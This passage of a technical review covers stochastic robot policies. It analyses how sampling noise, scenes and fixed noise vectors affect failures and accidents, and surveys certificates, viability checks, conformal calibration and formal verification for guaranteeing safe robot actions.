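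Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, ran policies many times from the same start states to see which ones further training could improve. They measured pass@k, the share of start states from which at least one of k rollouts succeeds. If q is the chance of success from one start state, at least one of two rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)², which is q(1 − q) higher than the chance for a single rollout. Averaged over start states, this increase is pass@2 minus pass@1, and it is exactly the within-scene variance.

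One diffusion policy for a simulated threading task succeeded in 32.1% of single rollouts. When it was given 32 rollouts from each start state, it succeeded at least once from 81.2% of them. The 18.8% of start states with no success account for only 28% of the failures, and the other 72% happened from start states where a different noise draw succeeded. That 72% is weaker support for working on the noise than it seems, because it treats a start state with one success in 32 the same as one with 20. Given only the 32.1% and 81.2% success rates, noise could account for anywhere from 13% to 89% of the variance in outcomes.

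*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) reports a similar gain for a diffusion policy, whose success rose from 31% to 48% when the researchers counted the best of several rollouts. If every rollout had a 31% chance of success regardless of the scene, the best of two would have reached 52%, so some scenes must have been much harder than others.

The share of failures due to noise can also change during training, so a measurement from one checkpoint may not hold for the next. Sun and colleagues tested each checkpoint of a threading policy from 500 start states, with 32 rollouts from each. Late in training, more start states had no successes and more had many, so the outcome depended more on the start state and less on the noise. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the policy fits its demonstrations too closely. With the GR00T checkpoints, the outcome came to depend more on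 the noise, but the later checkpoint succeeded only about half as often as the earlier one, so further training had evidently damaged its performance on the task.

### Retests on a real arm

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested four kinds of policy on a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Every test block used the same ten arrangements of the balls. In twelve pairs of blocks, Cowling ran an identical checkpoint twice, and 40 of the 120 outcomes changed. About 44 would have changed if the arrangement had made no difference. The ratio of 40 to 44 suggests that roughly 90% of the variance in outcomes was between runs of the same arrangement.

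The noise can't have caused all of that variation. A person put the balls back by hand before every rollout, the light varied, and the timing of the control loop may have varied too. The study also never retested ACT, the one policy of the four that draws no noise when it runs. If ACT's outcomes had changed almost as often, most of the variation would have had to come from something other than the noise.

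Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable. One checkpoint succeeded in 7 of 10 rollouts and, six days later, in only 2 of 10. The policy's repeated blocks varied 2.2 times as much as independent draws would, compared with 1.4 times for π0.5, although both figures could be due to chance. The robot draws new noise for every rollout, so the noise leaves the outcomes in a block independent and can't raise the expected ratio above 1. Any real excess must come from something that all ten rollouts in a block share, such as the day's lighting.

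Lighting seemed to matter for some of these policies. Diffusion Policy checkpoints trained on the original demonstrations started moving in 16 of 50 rollouts in bright light and 2 of 50 in dim light. The few seconds of stillness at the start of the demonstrations, while the operator got ready, had an even larger effect. Policies trained with this idle time never started moving in 106 of 110 rollouts, compared with 15 of 150 after Cowling removed it and retrained.

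### Familiar and unfamiliar scenes

The share of failures that comes from the noise depends on the test scenes as much as on the policy. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy succeeded in 91.1% of rollouts with the usual camera positions and 16.8% with changed ones. If a test used each kind of camera position half the time, overall success would be 54%, and the camera change would explain 56% of the variance in outcomes. The noise, the objects and all other factors would together account for the remaining 44%.

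Lee and colleagues tested the same remedy in familiar and unfamiliar scenes, which allows a more direct comparison. Opposite-pair training, which makes the policy less sensitive to its noise, halved π0.5's failures on LIBERO but prevented only about 13% of failures in the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Bad draws cause a large share of the remaining failures in familiar scenes, where the policy can usually produce a good action, but a smaller share in unfamiliar scenes, because there the policy often has no good action to sample.

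Household tasks probably resemble the second case more. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of a policy doing simulated chores. Failed grasps were the most common problem, but the policy also often misjudged depth or where objects were. When the robot hit something, it was nearly always an object it wasn't handling. Scores varied widely between trials of the same chore, which Rasouli and colleagues partly attribute to the arrangement of the scene. But that comparison used only one rollout per arrangement, so some of the variation may have come from the noise.

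### A severe tail without action noise

Tetteh and Fleming show that a robot can have severe tail risk even if its policy draws no noise. They trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning to reach goals among hazards. In testing, every policy took its mean action, which made it deterministic, and each of the 100 rollouts had a new layout. Across five algorithms and three tasks, the worst tenth of rollouts averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the safety budget of 25.

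That tail came from the layouts and from how the policies handled them. In a separate test, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards. The average cost of the worst tenth was 41 with one hazard, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. The result for two hazards did not fit this trend, and they trained only one policy for each number of hazards. In the highest-cost rollouts they plotted, violations built up over much of the run, which looks more like a persistent mistake than a single bad movement.

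These weren't diffusion or flow policies, and they used no cameras. Every rollout used the mean action, so the study also can't show how much sampling would have added to the tail.

### A share of variance is not a share of harm

These percentages don't measure what share of rare accidents the noise causes. Suppose a robot fails its task 40% of the time, mostly because of the scene, and also breaks a glass in 1 of 1,000 rollouts. The variance of task failure is 0.24, and the breakages can account for only about 0.001 of that 0.24. The noise could therefore cause all of the breakages or none of them, and its share of the variance would barely change.

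Even when the variance is computed for accidents themselves, splitting it between scenes and noise can understate how much the scenes matter. Suppose a tenth of the scenes each have a 10% chance of an accident and the rest have none. The overall accident rate is 1%, and the total variance is 0.0099, of which 0.009, or 91%, lies within scenes. But an engineer could prevent every accident either by keeping the robot out of the dangerous scenes or by eliminating the bad noise draws. Each accident requires both a dangerous scene and a bad draw, so there is no unique way to divide the accident rate between them.

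The most relevant evidence on harm is Fan and colleagues' 607 pairs of rollouts, each with one safe and one unsafe rollout from the same start state. They selected the pairs because the outcomes differed, so we can't use them to estimate what share of unsafe events depends on the noise draw. We can't estimate it from the huge gaps between constant noise vectors either, because fresh draws don't bias every decision in the same way.

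### An experiment that would settle it

The test needs many scenes, many noise draws in each and a count of unsafe events, such as excessive contact force. Sun and colleagues' design, with 32 rollouts from each of 500 start states, would be a good starting point. At π0's speed, these 16,000 rollouts would take about 32 hours of network time if each had 100 decisions. If 1 rollout in 1,000 is unsafe, the test would record about 16 unsafe events. If every scene is equally dangerous, nearly all of these events would fall in different scenes. If the danger comes from 1% of scenes, where each rollout has a 10% chance of an unsafe event, they would fall in about five scenes.

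Researchers should also replay the same 32 noise sequences in every scene instead of drawing new ones. The variance then splits into three parts:

total = scene + noise + interaction.

The noise part is large if some sequences are dangerous in nearly every scene, and the interaction is large if a sequence is dangerous only in particular scenes. Engineers could screen out sequences that are bad everywhere before deploying the robot, but they would have to check for draws that are bad in only one kind of scene while the robot is running. Lee and colleagues found that a noise vector pushes the robot in a similar direction in different scenes, which is a reason to expect some sequences to be bad everywhere. Over a whole rollout, however, the pushes partly cancel, and the gripper is in a different place each time the robot reaches the fortieth draw. It would therefore help to replay single draws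 as well, starting from saved states just before the gripper reaches a fragile object.

The scenes must be identical, which is hard to ensure. *Faster and Better?* (2026) found that the same seed in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, can produce different instructions. It can also produce different clutter, depending on how many episodes have already run. Even after a saved state is restored, the program may still check for success at target positions from another scene. Rasouli and colleagues reran a published policy with its official seeds, and its scores on three chores differed from the posted ones by more than 27 percentage points. They suspect that small changes in lighting and rendering were responsible. An experimenter who overlooked such differences would count their effects as noise. Running some combinations of scene and noise twice would reveal the problem, since any difference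 between the two runs must come from the simulator or the hardware.

A useful final comparison is to set the noise to zero. Rerunning the scenes that produced unsafe events this way would show which of those events disappear. Testing whether the deterministic robot causes as many unsafe events elsewhere would take roughly 16,000 more rollouts, each in a new scene.

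## Whether a well-chosen noise vector shrinks the tail or hides it

If bad noise draws cause some of a robot's accidents, using one tested noise vector at every decision might prevent those accidents. But the chosen vector may work badly in some scenes. The robot could then have just as many accidents as before, all in a few scenes that a short test is likely to miss.

### What a constant vector can rule out

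Engineers can recognise some bad draws before the robot moves, such as those in which the noise in any movement channel averages far from zero. They can test a single vector for such averages and reject it if it has any. A robot that uses only the accepted vector never makes such a draw.

Other draws are bad only in certain scenes. In the post example, the narrow interval of noise values that lead to a collision moves with the share of demonstrators who pass on each side. Suppose that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% across scenes, and that the interval always has the same small width w. Its position then follows a standard normal distribution across scenes, and the collision rates are:

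| Noise z | Share of rollouts that hit the post |
| --- | --- |
| Fresh draws | 0.28w |
| Always 0 | 0.40w |
| Always 1 | 0.24w |
| Always 2 | 0.05w |

Keeping z at 2 prevents about 80% of the collisions, because the interval lies that far out in few scenes. Keeping it at 0 increases them by about 40%. A constant vector can therefore make the tail smaller or larger. A search based on success rates would barely detect the difference, because with the toy policy's w of about 0.00025, all four collision rates are at most 1 in 10,000.

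A constant vector should also make faults easier to replay and fix, but engineers can get the same benefit with fresh noise. *Retriever* (2026), on building robot systems for long tasks, treats a random policy as a deterministic one with the noise as an extra input, so logging the seeds or the draws is enough to replay its choices. Even with the same noise, though, the fault may not recur. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports that when robot policies were rerun with the same seeds and unchanged weights, 28–58% of the paired episodes had different outcomes, depending on the test. In some pairs even the first camera images differed, and nobody has identified why.

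### Lucky vectors

Suppose 400 noise vectors each succeed in 90% of rollouts, and an engineer tries each one 25 times. Each has a 0.9²⁵ = 7.2% chance of succeeding every time, so about 29 of them will. Any of these will look perfect to the engineer, although it is no better than the other 399.

A held-out test corrects this error because its results were not used to choose the vector. In 50 new rollouts, the chosen vector would succeed about 45 times. The vector that Patil and colleagues chose for block picking did almost as well in its held-out test as in the search, so its high score was not just luck.

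Selection bias returns if someone runs several searches and reports the best result. Patil and colleagues report an average gain of 30 percentage points on seven simulated tasks with GR00T N1.5. When they repeated the search three times per task, the average gain was 20 points. In four of the seven tasks, the success rate behind the 30-point figure equals the best of the three repeats. An engineer who runs one search should expect a gain closer to 20 points than to 30.

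Held-out tests of 10 to 50 rollouts give a fair estimate of average success but little information about rare accidents. If a vector causes an accident in 1% of rollouts, there is a 47% chance that none will occur in 25 search trials and 50 held-out trials. With 5 search trials and 10 held-out trials, as in the cup-pushing experiment, the chance is 86%.

### The same average in fewer places

Suppose that with fresh noise a robot fails in 2% of rollouts from every start state, while with a constant noise vector it always fails from 2% of start states and never from the others. A test that runs each start state once can't distinguish these cases, but failures would follow very different patterns in a fleet of 100 robots. In the second row of the table, each robot works at its own station, always from the same start state, and completes 1,000 rollouts a day.

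| | Fresh noise | Constant vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Failures per day | about 20 at every station | 1,000 at each of about two stations, none elsewhere |
| Chance that three attempts from a random start state all fail | 8 in a million | 2% |
| All 100 robots meet the same new start state | about two fail | 2% chance that all fail, otherwise none |

The last row could describe a factory that changes its packaging overnight. Every robot uses the same vector, so if that vector fails on the new packaging, the whole fleet stops.

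Concentrated failures are easier to deal with if someone is monitoring the stations. If an engineer closes each station after its first accident, the constant vector causes about two accidents in total. With fresh noise, every station eventually has an accident, after 50 rollouts on average. This advantage disappears if nobody notices the harm, or if all the robots encounter the bad scene at once.

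Patil and colleagues' results on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, show some of this concentration. The noise vector with the best average succeeded in 79.0% of rollouts, close to the 81.6% for fresh noise. But its two worst tasks accounted for 68% of its failures, compared with 43% for fresh noise. On one task, it succeeded in only 18% of rollouts, versus 68% for fresh noise.

One public robot model already comes with a shared vector. Liu and colleagues note that the released DreamZero-14B, a world-action model, uses one fixed noise draw, and they compared it with noise redrawn at every decision:

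| Task | Fixed draw | Fresh draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mustard into the left bin | 65.8% | 77.5% |
| Marker into a mug | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| Butter above raisins | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Yellow block onto red block | 49.2% | 30.0% |

The fixed draw did worse on three tasks and much better on the fourth. Anyone who uses the model without changing its sampler gets the same strengths and weaknesses.

A constant noise vector can concentrate only the failures that depend on the noise, and in some policies these are a minority. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran another world-action model, Cosmos Policy, on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, with 30 fixed scenes per task and 16 noise seeds per scene, for a total of 11,520 rollouts. The first run succeeded in 64.3% of scenes, and all 16 runs failed in 22.6%. Allowing a second run raised the share of scenes with at least one success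 by 4.0 points, which implies that the noise accounts for about 17% of the variance in task failure. Most of this policy's failures were therefore already concentrated in particular scenes, though this may not be true of its accidents.

### Choosing for success or speed

Patil and colleagues scored their vectors on success and, in one simulated task, on speed. The average length of a successful block-picking rollout ranged from about 180 to 220 steps across vectors. Over the same path, a robot that takes 180 steps moves 22% faster on average than one that takes 220, and has about 49% more kinetic energy in a collision. A search that rewards speed would favour the faster vector unless the extra speed made the robot miss the block.

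Choosing a noise vector for success alone can also increase contact force. In the banana-picking experiment, Patil and colleagues show a failure with fresh noise, in which the gripper closed too high, and a success with the chosen vector, in which it closed at the correct height. If the vector achieved this by pushing the gripper down at every decision, it could press the gripper into the table in scenes where the grasp was already low enough, and the success reward would not reflect the contact. This is only a possibility, because nobody measured the contact force, but Lee and colleagues saw the same kind of fault when their uncorrected robot pressed down into objects.

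No one seems to have published a search that selects a constant noise vector by counting collisions or measuring force. Chen and colleagues came closest, giving any rollout with a constraint violation a score of zero, even if the robot completed the task. Their method optimises new noise at every decision, so its low violation rates don't show that a safe constant vector exists.

### New tasks, scenes and checkpoints

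A golden ticket can fail badly on related tasks, but it often transfers to some of them. Patil and colleagues found that the vector with the best average matched or beat fresh noise on seven of ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object, and on five in LIBERO-Spatial. Larger losses on the remaining tasks outweighed the gains. Searching on two tasks at once, which worked for the drawer, also raised average success at putting an eggplant in a sink or a basket from 42.0% to 74.5%. The searches had found no good vector for Square or Threading, so there was none to transfer.

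Moving the object may remove most of the gain. Patil and colleagues searched for the banana vector at a single location, where fresh noise succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and the vector in all 5. They then tested at four other locations, and the published totals for 50 trials are 68% for the vector and 50% for fresh noise. If these totals cover ten trials at each of the five locations, and the vector succeeded in all ten at the first, then at the other four it succeeded in 24 of 40 trials (60%) and fresh noise in 22 (55%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

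Noise chosen from the observation can adjust to a new scene, unlike a constant vector, and it has kept working under larger changes. Liu and colleagues trained their noise-choosing networks in simulation with a red cube and a red cup, then used them on the real robot with a black cube and a pink bowl. In another test, a fine-tuned π0.5 had to pass a cube from one arm to the other and place it in a bowl. It succeeded in 3 of 10 real trials without the network and 8 of 10 with it.

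There is little evidence on whether a vector still works after the policy is updated. Patil and colleagues raised a block-picking policy's average success from 38.5% to 96.0% by using vectors found for four of its checkpoints, but these averages don't show whether one checkpoint's vector works in another. It may not, because a vector that works by cancelling a regular error in the old checkpoint will introduce an error in a new checkpoint that has stopped making the original one. Until someone tests this, an engineer should search for a vector again and test it after every update.

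No other group seems to have published a replication of golden ticket search. The most direct criticism came in November 2026 from Lee and colleagues, who argue that searching for good noise leaves the policy as sensitive to noise as before.

### Middle courses

A robot could store five tested vectors and pick one at random for each rollout. If only one of the five fails from a certain start state, the robot fails there 20% of the time instead of every time. Engineers would give up some average success, because the other four vectors are usually worse than the best one, and they would have to find and test all five. Giving each robot in a fleet its own vector would prevent most simultaneous failures, but a robot whose vector fails at its station would still fail every time. Changing vectors at every decision would break up a constant push, but it would also make the search results irrelevant,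 because the search tested each vector on its own for whole rollouts.

Picking the best option for each scene would work better than picking at random, but it requires reliably predicting which one will succeed. Yuan and colleagues restored the simulator to 48 decision points and tried 16 action chunks from each. At 42 of these points, the task ended the same way whichever chunk the robot executed. Choosing with knowledge of the outcomes raised success from 68.9% to 79.2%, and the whole gain came from the other six. In a separate test on complete tasks, the best of 17 practical scoring rules raised success only from 65.9% to 66.8%, a gain that could be due to chance.

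Choosing among normal draws of the noise vector doesn't help if they all fail. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a case where all 64 fresh draws ended about 6 cm from the target. Optimised noise reached the target, but its median length was 37.7, compared with 17.9 for normal draws. Noise of twice the normal length makes some policies fail completely, so reaching one target this way may create new risks elsewhere.

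Another compromise is to use the chosen vector first and draw fresh noise after a failure. This should help in scenes that fail only with that vector, but not in scenes that fail with almost any noise, which experiments in *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) suggest are common. Allowing a diffusion policy up to five attempts without resetting the scene raised its average success on six simulated tasks from 47.0% to 59.1%. Success rose from 46.7% to 80.7% for opening a door, but only from 36.0% to 37.3% for poking a cube, where five independent attempts would have reached 89%. A failed attempt can leave the object in a position that no demonstration covered, which may explain part of the shortfall. Even when Yuan and colleagues restarted the whole scene, a second run succeeded in only about 11% of the scenes where the first had failed.

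Retrying with fresh noise loses the predictability of a constant vector and brings back the rare draws that the vector excluded. Lee and colleagues propose removing each channel's average from the fresh noise, which avoids both a constant push and extreme channel averages. But this loses the gains of a vector tuned to the task and removes only a kind of bad draw that researchers already understand.

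### A test that would settle the matter

A fair test would compare fresh noise with several vectors from separate searches, perhaps five, because one vector's accident rate doesn't show how well the method works. Each of the six options would run once from the same 10,000 held-out start states, and the simulator would record unsafe events such as excessive contact force. At π0's speed, the 60,000 rollouts would take about five days of network time on one graphics card if each had 100 decisions.

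If fresh noise causes an unsafe event in 1% of rollouts, 10,000 rollouts will produce about 100 events. A noise vector that halves the rate will produce about 50 in the same number of rollouts, a difference of about four standard errors. If the rate with fresh noise were 1 in 1,000, the counts would be about 10 and 5, too few to tell a real improvement from chance, so rarer events would need a larger test.

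The researchers should then take every start state that produced an unsafe event and rerun it 20 times with the same noise option and new environment randomness. If a vector shrinks the tail, it will cause fewer unsafe events than fresh noise in the main test. If it only hides the tail, the total will be about the same, but the events will recur in most of the reruns. Comparing the five vectors' lists of unsafe start states would also be useful. If the lists barely overlap, giving robots different vectors would protect a fleet from failing all at once. If they are nearly the same, the danger comes from those scenes, and choosing another vector won't remove it.

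## Whether a guarantee for one action covers a whole task

A certificate guarantees the chunk it covers, whereas testing a noise vector can show only that the vector's accident rate is probably low. The guarantee ends with that chunk, which lasted only 0.2 seconds in most of Moroncelli and Roveda's tests on Can. A robot that makes two decisions per second needs 2,400 safe chunks in a row to complete a 20-minute task safely.

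### Dead ends

A robot can reach a dead end through a series of safe actions. Suppose an arm reaches into a cabinet between a glass and the side wall, and every chunk on the way in passes the check. Once the hand is inside, every continuation the policy samples would hit the glass or the wall. The arm could physically withdraw, but no demonstrator did so there, and the policy never samples that movement.

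Moroncelli and Roveda measure a policy's ability to avoid dead ends with a quantity they call safe control authority. Let W_ℓ(s) be the highest achievable chance of finding a certified chunk at each of the next ℓ decisions, starting from state s and choosing among N fresh samples each time. Then

W₀(s) = 1 and W_ℓ(s) = E[max W_{ℓ−1}(f(s, aᵢ))].

Here f(s, a) is the state after chunk a, and the maximum covers only the samples that pass the certificate. The maximum is zero if no sample passes, and W is 1 once the robot has reached its goal. The best chunk at each decision is therefore the one that leaves the robot most likely to keep finding certified chunks.

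Suppose every sample passes the check at one decision, but each has a 50% chance of leading to open space and a 50% chance of leading to a dead end. With eight samples, the probability that at least one leads to open space is 1 − 0.5⁸ = 99.6%, and a robot that looks ahead can choose it. A robot that executes the first sample that passes the check enters the dead end half the time, no matter how many samples it draws. If the policy never samples the way to open space, W is zero for any N.

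Moroncelli and Roveda also prove a limit on the chance of running out of safe chunks. They assume a set of states from which at least a share β of the policy's samples both pass the certificate and keep the robot within the set. If the robot executes such a sample whenever it has one, the chance that some batch in ℓ decisions contains none is at most

ℓ(1 − β)^N.

With β = 0.5, the limits are:

| Samples per decision | 100 decisions | 2,400 decisions |
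| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 39% | above 100%, so no limit |
| 16 | 0.15% | 3.7% |
| 24 | 0.0006% | 0.014% |

The limit grows in proportion to the length of the task but shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, so long tasks need only a few more samples per decision. The number of samples needed depends much more on β. At β = 0.1, the robot needs 110 samples per decision to keep the limit for 100 decisions below 0.1%. β must hold in every state of the set, so a policy that averages 0.5 but drops close to zero in a few states has no useful limit.

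### Looking several decisions ahead

W takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so Moroncelli and Roveda estimate a simpler quantity, called viability, in CAST-V, a version of their method. The program simulates four continuations of eight decisions each from the end state of each certified candidate. A candidate's viability is the share of these continuations in which the program finds a certified chunk at all eight decisions, or at every decision before the robot reaches the goal. The robot executes the candidate with the highest predicted task success among those with a viability of at least 0.5.

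The test of the viability check used a simulated wheeled robot that could pass an obstacle on either side, with a forbidden zone blocking one route. The robot reached its goal without entering the zone in 99% of 1,500 rollouts with the check and 81% without it. It never entered the zone in either case. Most failures without the check were stalls, in which the robot had committed to the blocked route and could only brake.

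Looking one, two or four decisions ahead gave success rates of only 80–83%, because the robot had to look further ahead to recognise the blocked route before committing to it. Drawing more samples didn't make up for not looking ahead. With 1,024 samples per decision and no viability check, success fell to 14%, because the critic's errors again did more harm in a larger batch.

A stall is harmless for a wheeled robot but not for one that must keep moving to stay upright. In a test where a simulated humanoid had to walk without falling or exceeding a limit on its effort, the viability check raised the success rate from 57% to 86%.

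The check can lower the success rate. On the Can task with a forbidden pillar in the workspace, success fell from 88% to 77% because choosing actions that left more ways to continue slowed the robot. The check also requires a model that can simulate the next few seconds. On Can, that model was a copy of the simulator, which a real robot doesn't have. A version that learned viability from recorded rollouts needed no simulated continuations and reached 95% on the blocked-route test.

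### Ending every check with a stop

A robot can avoid depending on its next samples if each check includes a way to stop. PACS, the path-consistent filter, certifies a braking motion together with each chunk. If no later sample passes, the robot executes the braking motion certified with the last chunk.

Moroncelli and Roveda prove that this protects the robot for the whole task if the obstacles don't move, the model of the robot is exact and the robot can brake safely from its starting state. Every certified chunk and every step of braking leaves the robot able to stop safely. The proof doesn't depend on the noise draws or the number of decisions.

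With moving obstacles, the guarantee lasts only until the robot has stopped. In a test with a simulated pedestrian, 50 of 7,500 rollouts ended in contact, always after the robot had stopped. Standing still may be acceptable when someone walks into a robot, but it does not prevent harm if an arm stops while pressing on a glass or holding a pan over a flame.

### Guarantees for whole rollouts

With a moving obstacle, the certificate also depends on its margin for forecast errors, which conformal calibration can set from past cases. A margin that covers 99% of individual forecasts is too small for a rollout with many forecasts. When Moroncelli and Roveda used such margins on the Can task, the obstacle moved outside them at least once in 57% of rollouts.

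The remedy is to give each past rollout a single score, its largest forecast error:

S = max ‖forecast position − actual position‖ / σ,

where σ sets the scale for each forecast. The program sorts the scores of n past rollouts, takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and multiplies every σ by it to get the margins. A new rollout then stays within all its margins with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For ε = 5%, the margins had to be 30% wider than before, and the obstacle left them in 4.5% of rollouts. The wider margins also made the task harder, and success fell from 70% to 64%.

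For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the method needs at least 999 past rollouts to give a finite margin. With exactly 999, the margin is the largest error among them. If the new rollout comes from the same distribution as the past ones, each of the 1,000 rollouts is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the margin.

These margins cover errors in forecasting the obstacle but not errors in predicting the robot. The proven limit on the chance of a violation is therefore ε plus the chance that errors in predicting the robot use up the remaining clearance. In the test with ε = 5%, this happened in 12% of rollouts, so the limit was about 17%, although none of the 200 rollouts ended in a collision.

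The same calculation can include the policy's noise. An engineer could run the policy 999 times with fresh noise and record the peak contact force in each rollout. The probability that the next rollout exceeds the largest recorded force would be at most 1 in 1,000. This bound would cover the combined variation from noise, scenes and environment, but the largest recorded force might be enough to break a glass.

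### What an average guarantee leaves out

The stated probability is an average over both the calibration rollouts and the new one, so a particular calibration set can produce a margin with a higher miss rate. With 999 rollouts and a target of 1 in 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that the margin's true miss rate is above 2 in 1,000. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee, in which the miss rate stays below the target with a stated confidence over the calibration data. For 95% confidence at the same target, the margin has to be set to the largest error from about 3,000 rollouts, which is as many as it takes to show the same rate by counting failures.

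The guarantee also holds only on average across scenes. If the average miss rate is 1 in 1,000, a robot that always works in one of the worst 1% of scenes could have a miss rate of 1 in 10.

Calibration also assumes that future rollouts resemble past ones. A new shelf, a moved camera or a retrained policy can break this assumption, and then the stated probability no longer applies.

Calibration can break the assumption if the surroundings react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Suppose calibration shows that a robot should keep 50 cm from pedestrians instead of 30 cm. Pedestrians may then walk differently around it, and nobody knows whether 50 cm is enough for the way they now walk. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous shift because it comes from a change to the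 robot's controller.

One correction is to limit how much the score can change when the policy changes, and to add that amount to the margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* does this after every update. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two existing methods with weaker guarantees. One controls only the long-run average of misses, and the other shows that repeated calibration eventually converges but gives no guarantee after each update. Moroncelli and Roveda avoid the problem by assuming that the obstacle ignores the robot, but a person reaching across a table usually reacts to it.

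### Proving safety for a whole set of noise vectors

Formal verification tries to prove that a policy is safe rather than estimate its probability of failure. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from falsification, which searches for a failure but does not prove safety if it finds none. For a policy's noise, verification would have to show that every noise vector in a large set leads to a safe action.

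A verifier does this by passing the whole set through the network at once. It often represents the set as a zonotope, which is a box that a linear map may have stretched or sheared:

{c + G·e, with every entry of e between −1 and 1}.

The vector c is the centre, and the columns of the matrix G give the directions in which the set extends. A linear layer turns one zonotope exactly into another, but a ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, usually produces a set that isn't a zonotope, so the verifier encloses that set in a larger zonotope. If the input to a ReLU unit ranges from −1 to 1, the output ranges from 0 to 1, but the standard enclosure ranges from −0.5 to 1, which is 50% too wide.

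These errors compound from layer to layer. If each of 20 layers made the set 50% too wide, the final set would be about 3,300 times too wide, and it would contain unsafe actions even if the policy could never produce one. The errors grow further in a flow-matching policy because it runs its network several times per decision; π0 runs it ten times. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the limit of current tools at a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often have millions of parameters. When they ran verification on a planner with 756 neurons, the computed region grew without bound even though the simulated paths stayed close together.

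Gaussian noise adds a difficulty of its own, because it has no largest value and any bounded set leaves some draws out. If a verifier proves that every vector in a set is safe, the chance of an unsafe action in K decisions is at most

K × (probability that a draw falls outside the set).

A box must extend from −6.2 to 6.2 in every dimension to contain all but one in a million of π0's noise draws, each of which has 1,600 numbers. Over 100 decisions, a proof covering that box would still leave up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a draw outside it. The box would also include vectors 6.2 times as long as a typical draw, and some policies fail with noise only 1.5 times the typical length, so the verifier would find unsafe actions that the robot would practically never sample.

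If some noise values in the set make the policy steer between two safe routes and collide, no proof can cover the whole set. The verifier has to divide the set into smaller boxes, prove as many of them safe as it can and add up the probability of the rest. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that does this by repeatedly splitting the boxes for which its bounds are inconclusive. The resulting limits on the failure probability hold with certainty, and the method can handle unbounded inputs such as Gaussian noise.

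This would work well for the toy policy that passes a post. That policy has one noise number and collides only when the number is within about 0.0001 of zero, so a few splits would be enough to find the true rate of about 1 in 10,000. But for a policy with 28 noise numbers, splitting every dimension once produces 2²⁸ boxes, or about 270 million.

Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, did verify the noise of a small diffusion planner. They look for boxes of noise in which every vector gives a path that satisfies the constraints, then sample only from those boxes. The probability of a box under normal sampling is the product, over all dimensions, of

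Φ(upper edge) − Φ(lower edge).

The restricted planner satisfies the constraints with probability 1. It does this through how it chooses the noise, and the guarantee comes from a proof rather than a test.

Giacomarra and colleagues used only six deterministic sampling steps to make verification feasible, but each check of a box still took about two hours. A box starts with a half-width of 0.01 and grows by 0.005 per check, so reaching 0.1 would take 19 checks, or about 38 hours. In 28 dimensions, a box of that size around zero contains about 1 in 10³¹ normal draws, so the proof covers almost none of the original policy's behaviour. The proof also applies to only one starting condition, whereas a robot with cameras receives a new observation at every decision. Verifying the diffusion planner on a three-dimensional task was not feasible.

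### Verifying a smaller part of the system

Because verifying large policies is infeasible, some researchers verify a small component and keep the rest fixed. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the camera images to 32 numbers and passes a zonotope around those numbers through a small flow-matching policy. Set-based training penalizes the width of the resulting set of actions, which teaches the policy to react less to small changes in its input.

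Huang and colleagues use a zonotope to represent camera shifts of up to 1 mm and 1°, not noise. Their policy is a variant of *VITA* (2025), which starts its flow from the camera image instead of a random vector, so it has no noise draw to verify. Applying the method to Gaussian noise would require a much larger set. Their set has a half-width of 0.24, while covering all but one in a million draws of 28 noise numbers takes a half-width of about 5.5.

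Set-based training made the enclosure far more accurate. It was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change in action that a search could find, compared with over 500 times for policies trained in other ways. Even so, Huang and colleagues use conformal calibration for their main guarantee because it gives a tighter limit. In 99% of cases, a random camera shift changed the action by at most 0.11 units after set-based training and by at most 0.19 after ordinary training.

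This limit doesn't cover a whole task. Each score is the largest change the camera shift causes in the action across 16 states, which come from recorded rollouts of other policies. The score therefore doesn't measure how far the robot would drift if it acted on the shifted images throughout a task. It also doesn't show that the action without a shift is safe.

Nath and colleagues do obtain a guarantee for a whole movement, by leaving the generative planner unverified and checking a small controller that follows its plans. Their method, certified local stabilization, works as follows:

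1. The planner samples a complete path, and the program then treats this path as fixed.
2. A controller with at most 100 neurons steers the robot back towards the path when it deviates.
3. The verifier computes every position the robot could reach over the next 100 time steps, for all starting states in a small region and all disturbances up to a given size.
4. If all these positions are safe and the last ones lie in the goal, the program stores the path in a library.
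5. When the robot runs, the planner samples a new path, and the robot follows the most similar one in the library.

The noise draw only determines which verified path the robot follows, so a bad draw no longer produces a dangerous movement. In a simulation of a quadcopter with a diffusion planner, 78.5% of 126 sampled paths were safe when the quadcopter executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe when the controller followed them. The verified paths were safe from every start in the region.

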